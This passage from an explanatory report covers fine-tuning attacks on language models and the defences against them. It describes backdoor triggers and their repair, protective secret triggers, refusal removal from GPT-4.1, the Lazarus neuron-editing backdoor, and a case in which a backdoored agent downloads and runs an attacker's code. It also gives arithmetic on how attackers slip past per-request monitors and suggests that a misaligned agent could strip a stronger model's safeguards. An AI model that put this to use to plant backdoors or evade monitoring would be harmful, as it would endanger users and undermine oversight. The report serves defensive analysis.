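Here r is the unsafe response, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the list of numbers that represents token i. A high score means a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the response. Patcher then splits the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger, so the defender does not need to know the trigger's length.

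In tests with film reviews as the harmless part of the training data, this step found between 91% and 97% of the trigger's tokens, depending on the attack. Between 82% and 89% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger. Missing part of a trigger is worse than including a few extra words, because the next step has to activate the backdoor to train against it.

That step trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without the suspected trigger. The KL penalties described earlier limit other changes to its behaviour. Gao and colleagues used 150 harmless and 150 harmful examples by default.

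Across five attacks and four tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, the repair lowered the attacks' success rates from between 91% and 99% to between 0% and 5%. Accuracy on the tasks fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning, one of the methods that Gao and colleagues used for comparison, left success rates between 78% and 99%. They also removed parts of Patcher to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the range across the five attacks on the film-review task:

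| Repair | Attack success with the trigger | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| Patcher | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| Patcher without triggered requests | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| Patcher without the KL penalties | 1–5% | 49% |

The backdoor survived almost intact when the repair left out the triggered requests, which is further evidence that a repair needs the trigger or something close to it. Without the penalties, the repair removed the backdoor but also the model's ability to do the task, since 49% accuracy is no better than guessing whether a review is positive or negative. A repair could therefore look excellent if only the attack's success rate is reported, even though it ruined the model.

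Patcher also worked when the poisoning rate varied from 5% to 60%. With only 50 clean examples instead of 300, the attacks still succeeded 7% to 10% of the time. Gao and colleagues then designed attacks to defeat their method, including one triggered by a situation rather than a fixed phrase. Patcher reduced that attack's success rate from 72% to 1%. Another attack had two separate triggers and required two rounds of repair. The researchers assumed that the reported prompt contained both triggers. If it had contained only one, the defender would have had no direct evidence of the other.

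These results are strong, but the method's own developers obtained them, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Papers proposing newer attacks generally report that their backdoors survive at least some existing defences.

The method also depends on someone reporting a failure, which limits where it can help. A company that unknowingly deploys a poisoned model may hear from a user who triggered the backdoor by accident. An attacker who trains a model through a fine-tuning API for their own use has no reason to report that the attack worked. The provider would have to catch a harmful answer through its own monitoring, and could then withdraw the model instead of repairing it. Repair is therefore most useful to victims of poisoned data or models who want to keep using their models.

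### Using a secret trigger to protect a model

A provider can also plant its own backdoor to make a model safer. Wang, Li and colleagues proposed this in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024). The provider adds a few harmful requests with refusals to the customer's dataset and puts a secret trigger in each one. After training, the provider adds the same trigger to every conversation without showing it to the customer.

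If s is the secret trigger, x a harmful request, r a refusal and c a compliant answer, an attacker's dataset now contains two conflicting lessons:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(c | x; θ) − Σ log p(r | s + x; θ)

The model can reduce both sums by complying with plain requests and refusing those that contain s. An ordinary backdoor attack has the same structure, with the two responses swapped. The customer can only use the model with s present, so the harmful behaviour it has learned should stay inactive. Wang and colleagues reported that as few as 11 safety examples could restore a maliciously fine-tuned model to about its original level of safety.

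Unlike an audit, this approach does not require the provider to decide which customers are attackers, so it avoids false accusations. Egler and colleagues accordingly class it with methods that change the fine-tuning process rather than those that detect an attack. It offers no protection once the weights are public, because users can then leave out the secret trigger.

There is still little evidence on how well this defence works against jailbreak-tuning. An attacker who trains the model on a trigger t will later send requests that contain t, and the provider will add s. The model receives both triggers together, a combination that appears in neither the attacker's examples nor the provider's, so nothing in the training determines which one should control its response. The provider could add safety examples that contain both, but only if it had found t in the data.

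If a protective trigger works like the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, a provider would not need many more safety examples for a large dataset than for a small one. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models memorise and reveal their triggers. If this also applies to protective triggers, a customer could learn the trigger and try to train the model to ignore it.

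## What should fine-tuning providers and users of modified models do differently?

No available defence reliably stops fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals, so Murphy and colleagues advise developers to plan for that removal. They argue that until someone finds safeguards that survive tampering, releasing a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", a version with the same abilities that will serve any harmful purpose. Their argument covers open-weight models and closed models that customers can fine-tune through an API.

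The argument needs four premises:

- Anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove almost all of its refusals.
- The attacked model keeps the original's abilities.
- Neither the provider's moderation nor the model's own safety training reliably prevents the attack.
- Nothing else stops the attacker from using the result.

The evidence for easy removal is good. Murphy and colleagues needed ten minutes of engineering, and less than an hour in total, to make a version of GPT-4.1 that answers harmful requests. The evidence that abilities survive is decent but indirect, because it comes from MMLU rather than harmful tasks. Murphy and colleagues also point out that a provider's moderation has to block every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. The last premise holds for open weights but is doubtful for a closed model, which the attacker can use only on the provider's servers.

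### Which harms depend on refusals?

A model helps with a harmful task only if it agrees to and is able to. Roughly,

chance of useful help = (chance of complying) × (chance of succeeding at the task)

Suppose an attack raises a model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 95%. For a task the model can do 90% of the time, such as writing a convincing scam message, the share of requests that get useful help rises from 1.8% to 85.5%. For a task it can do 1% of the time, the share rises from 0.02% to 0.95%. Both shares grow about 48-fold, but the attacker still gets only about one good result per hundred attempts at the harder task, and has to recognise it. If a later model can do the harder task half the time, the same attack gets useful help 47.5% of the time.

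Refusals therefore matter most for harms already within a model's ability. For very difficult projects, the model's lack of ability is the main protection, and it weakens as models improve. Murphy and colleagues similarly write of their own results that if every attacked model is fully willing to help, what matters most is how capable it is, which StrongREJECT can't measure.

Some harms don't involve a refusal. For example, a backdoor might make a coding model write vulnerable code in response to an ordinary request, which the model has no reason to refuse.

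A fine-tuning API gives a determined attacker little that they couldn't get by downloading an open-weight model of similar ability, if one is available. The API adds the most risk when the closed model is clearly more capable than any open one.

### What a provider can still control

A provider that keeps the weights can check who its customers are, watch how they use their models and withdraw a model at any time. These measures limit what an attacker can do with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but they don't restore the refusals.

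Monitoring works best against harms that take many requests. If a monitor flags each harmful request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker makes n requests without a flag is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has only a 1% chance of catching each harmful answer, an attacker who needs one answer escapes 99% of the time. One who needs 100 answers escapes 37% of the time, and one who needs 500 escapes less than 1% of the time. A fraud that depends on thousands of messages is therefore much more likely to be caught than a single request for dangerous instructions. These figures overstate the provider's chances, though. An attacker's requests tend to resemble each other, so a monitor that misses one may miss most of them, and a provider can't close an account over one flag if honest customers also set off flags.

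The "evil twin" claim is therefore a sound assumption about what the model will do after an attack, but it overstates what an attacker can do with a closed model. Murphy and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that providers might manage the problem without fully tamper-resistant models if they apply stricter moderation to more susceptible models.

Such moderation would have to count harmful examples, because their number matters more than their share of the dataset. Limiting dataset size wouldn't help much, because honest customers also use small datasets. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

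### What the providers offered in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, the four OpenAI models in Murphy and colleagues' main comparison, on 14 January 2027.

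These limits make an attack harder to start, since an attacker would now need an established account. But security does not seem to be the reason for them, so they are not evidence that OpenAI was responding to the research. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI-written code, attributes them to newer models reducing the need for fine-tuning.

While its fine-tuning service lasts, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts, according to the June 2026 version of its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. It blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail, and tells the customer which categories were responsible. It also asks customers to run their own evaluations. None of the 13 categories is specifically about vulnerable code, and OpenAI does not describe adding phrases from the customer's training data to the test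 requests.

Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* announced a preview of fine-tuning through Amazon's Bedrock service, available on request in one US region. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Anthropic model listed in *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), but nobody could start a new fine-tuning job on it. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers can't fine-tune a model once it has "legacy" status, which Claude 3 Haiku had received in that region on 10 March. AWS retired it there on 10 September.

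By the end of September, the same rule had closed every Llama model on the July list to new jobs. The only models left on that list were Amazon's own, except for one image generator that AWS had also retired, though AWS may have added others since. For reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way of scoring answers, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Amazon model and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B.

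In November 2026, Google Cloud still offered supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning of its Gemini models, and let customers continue tuning a model they had already tuned. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Access may be narrower for some methods. In *Allowlist request*, a customer asking Google for permission to use supervised tuning on 3.1 Flash-Lite reported seeing only the older 2.5 models as options.

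Google's overview of these methods does not mention safety screening, though there may be some. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Bedrock moderated fine-tuning but Google's Vertex AI did not. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training, but the customer chooses what it measures, and the example given is fluency. Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 describes stricter handling on Azure. A job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

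Reinforcement tuning complicates these checks. A supervised dataset contains the answers the model will imitate, so a provider can read them. In reinforcement tuning, the model writes its own answers and the customer's scoring rule determines which ones training encourages, so the provider has to examine that rule as well. A model that has passed its tests needs testing again after each further round of tuning.

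### Have attackers used these methods outside research?

Murphy and colleagues carried out their attacks themselves, so their results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft has not observed attackers using a related technique it calls Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons. Lazarus involves no fine-tuning, so this is not evidence of how often criminals use fine-tuning attacks.

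A lack of reports would be weak evidence of safety, because attacks can go unreported. When someone misuses their own copy of an open model, the people they harm would not notice that the model had been changed. A backdoor in a model that somebody else uses may stay inactive for months. A provider that catches an attack can disable the model without disclosing the attack.

### Which measures suit whom?

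The right precautions depend on whether the attacker is the model's user or someone else. When people misuse their own copy of an open-weight model, severity matters but stealth adds little. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor these users or take the model back, so the developer can prevent the harm only before release. When someone receives a model that an attacker has compromised, stealth is the main danger, because the user would soon replace a model that misbehaved openly.

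| Measure | Who can apply it | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk as if refusals were gone | The developer, before releasing weights or offering fine-tuning | Deciding whether and how to release the model | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| Test the fine-tuned model, using cues from its training data | The fine-tuning provider, or a company training its own model | Harmful behaviour that appears only with a cue | Cues that the tester does not recognise |
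| Check accounts and monitor use | A provider that keeps the weights | Misuse that takes many requests | A single harmful answer |
| Record where weights came from and compare them with the original | The publisher and whoever deploys the model | Changes made after publication | A backdoor that was already in the original |
| Limit an agent's permissions | Whoever runs the agent | Harmful actions, whatever the trigger | Harmful text or code that a person later uses |

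Murphy and colleagues ask developers to test a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it in any fine-tunable form. They also want a formal assurance case, a written argument with evidence, that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. A developer could do this by removing the model's refusals and then testing what it can do. Removing the refusals is not a serious obstacle, since Murphy and colleagues did this to GPT-4.1 in under an hour.

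Measuring a model's abilities is harder. A public test of whether a model can help with an extreme crime could itself serve as instructions, so Murphy and colleagues want researchers to develop such tests under controlled conditions. A model may also score poorly only because the testers didn't use it well. If the developer can't make a convincing case, it can still release the model without fine-tuning, or offer fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted.

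Regulators could adopt the same approach. A policy brief from the research institute Stanford HAI discusses the idea that a model need not count as high risk if its guardrails make it refuse high-risk instructions. The brief argues that fine-tuning services fundamentally conflict with those guardrails. A risk rating based on refusals would then apply only to the original model, not to the versions customers make from it.

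A safety test of the original model is little evidence that it is still safe after a customer fine-tunes it. OpenAI and Microsoft both describe testing models after fine-tuning. A backdoored model can still pass if the test requests lack its trigger, so a provider should repeat the test using the system prompts, phrases and formats that recur in the customer's fine-tuning data.

Honest customers have reason to run the same test, because they may have collected poisoned data without knowing it. They also know what their model is for, so they can check for problems that a provider's general test may not cover, such as vulnerable code from a bank's coding assistant.

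**Publishers should record where weights came from.** Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, quoted by Help Net Security, describes provenance as knowing a model's source and that nobody has changed it between the developer and deployment. A publisher can support this by issuing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, which recipients can compare with the hash of the file they downloaded. For a fine-tuned model, the publisher should also record the base model and the training data, because a matching hash only shows that the file is the one the publisher made.

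Companies that build their own models need these records too. An attacker using Lazarus must be able to modify the stored weights, and Microsoft warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could allow this. Checking a model only when it first arrives would miss later changes.

Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce the damage from a hidden behaviour, which an agent that can run commands could otherwise cause directly. In one of Microsoft's examples, a change of date activated the backdoor during a routine task. The agent then downloaded the attacker's code and ran it with its existing permissions.

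Microsoft's advice addresses several steps in that sequence. Restricting outbound network traffic can block the download. Running code in an isolated sandbox limits what it can reach, and giving the agent only the permissions it needs limits what it can read or change. Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions, gives that person a chance to stop the attack. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, so they are useful against backdoors that no test has found.

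Approval is probably the least dependable of them, because a person who approves dozens of routine commands a day may approve a harmful one. Starting a fine-tuning job also belongs on the list of high-impact actions. Murphy and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI agent with limited abilities could in future remove a much more powerful model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.
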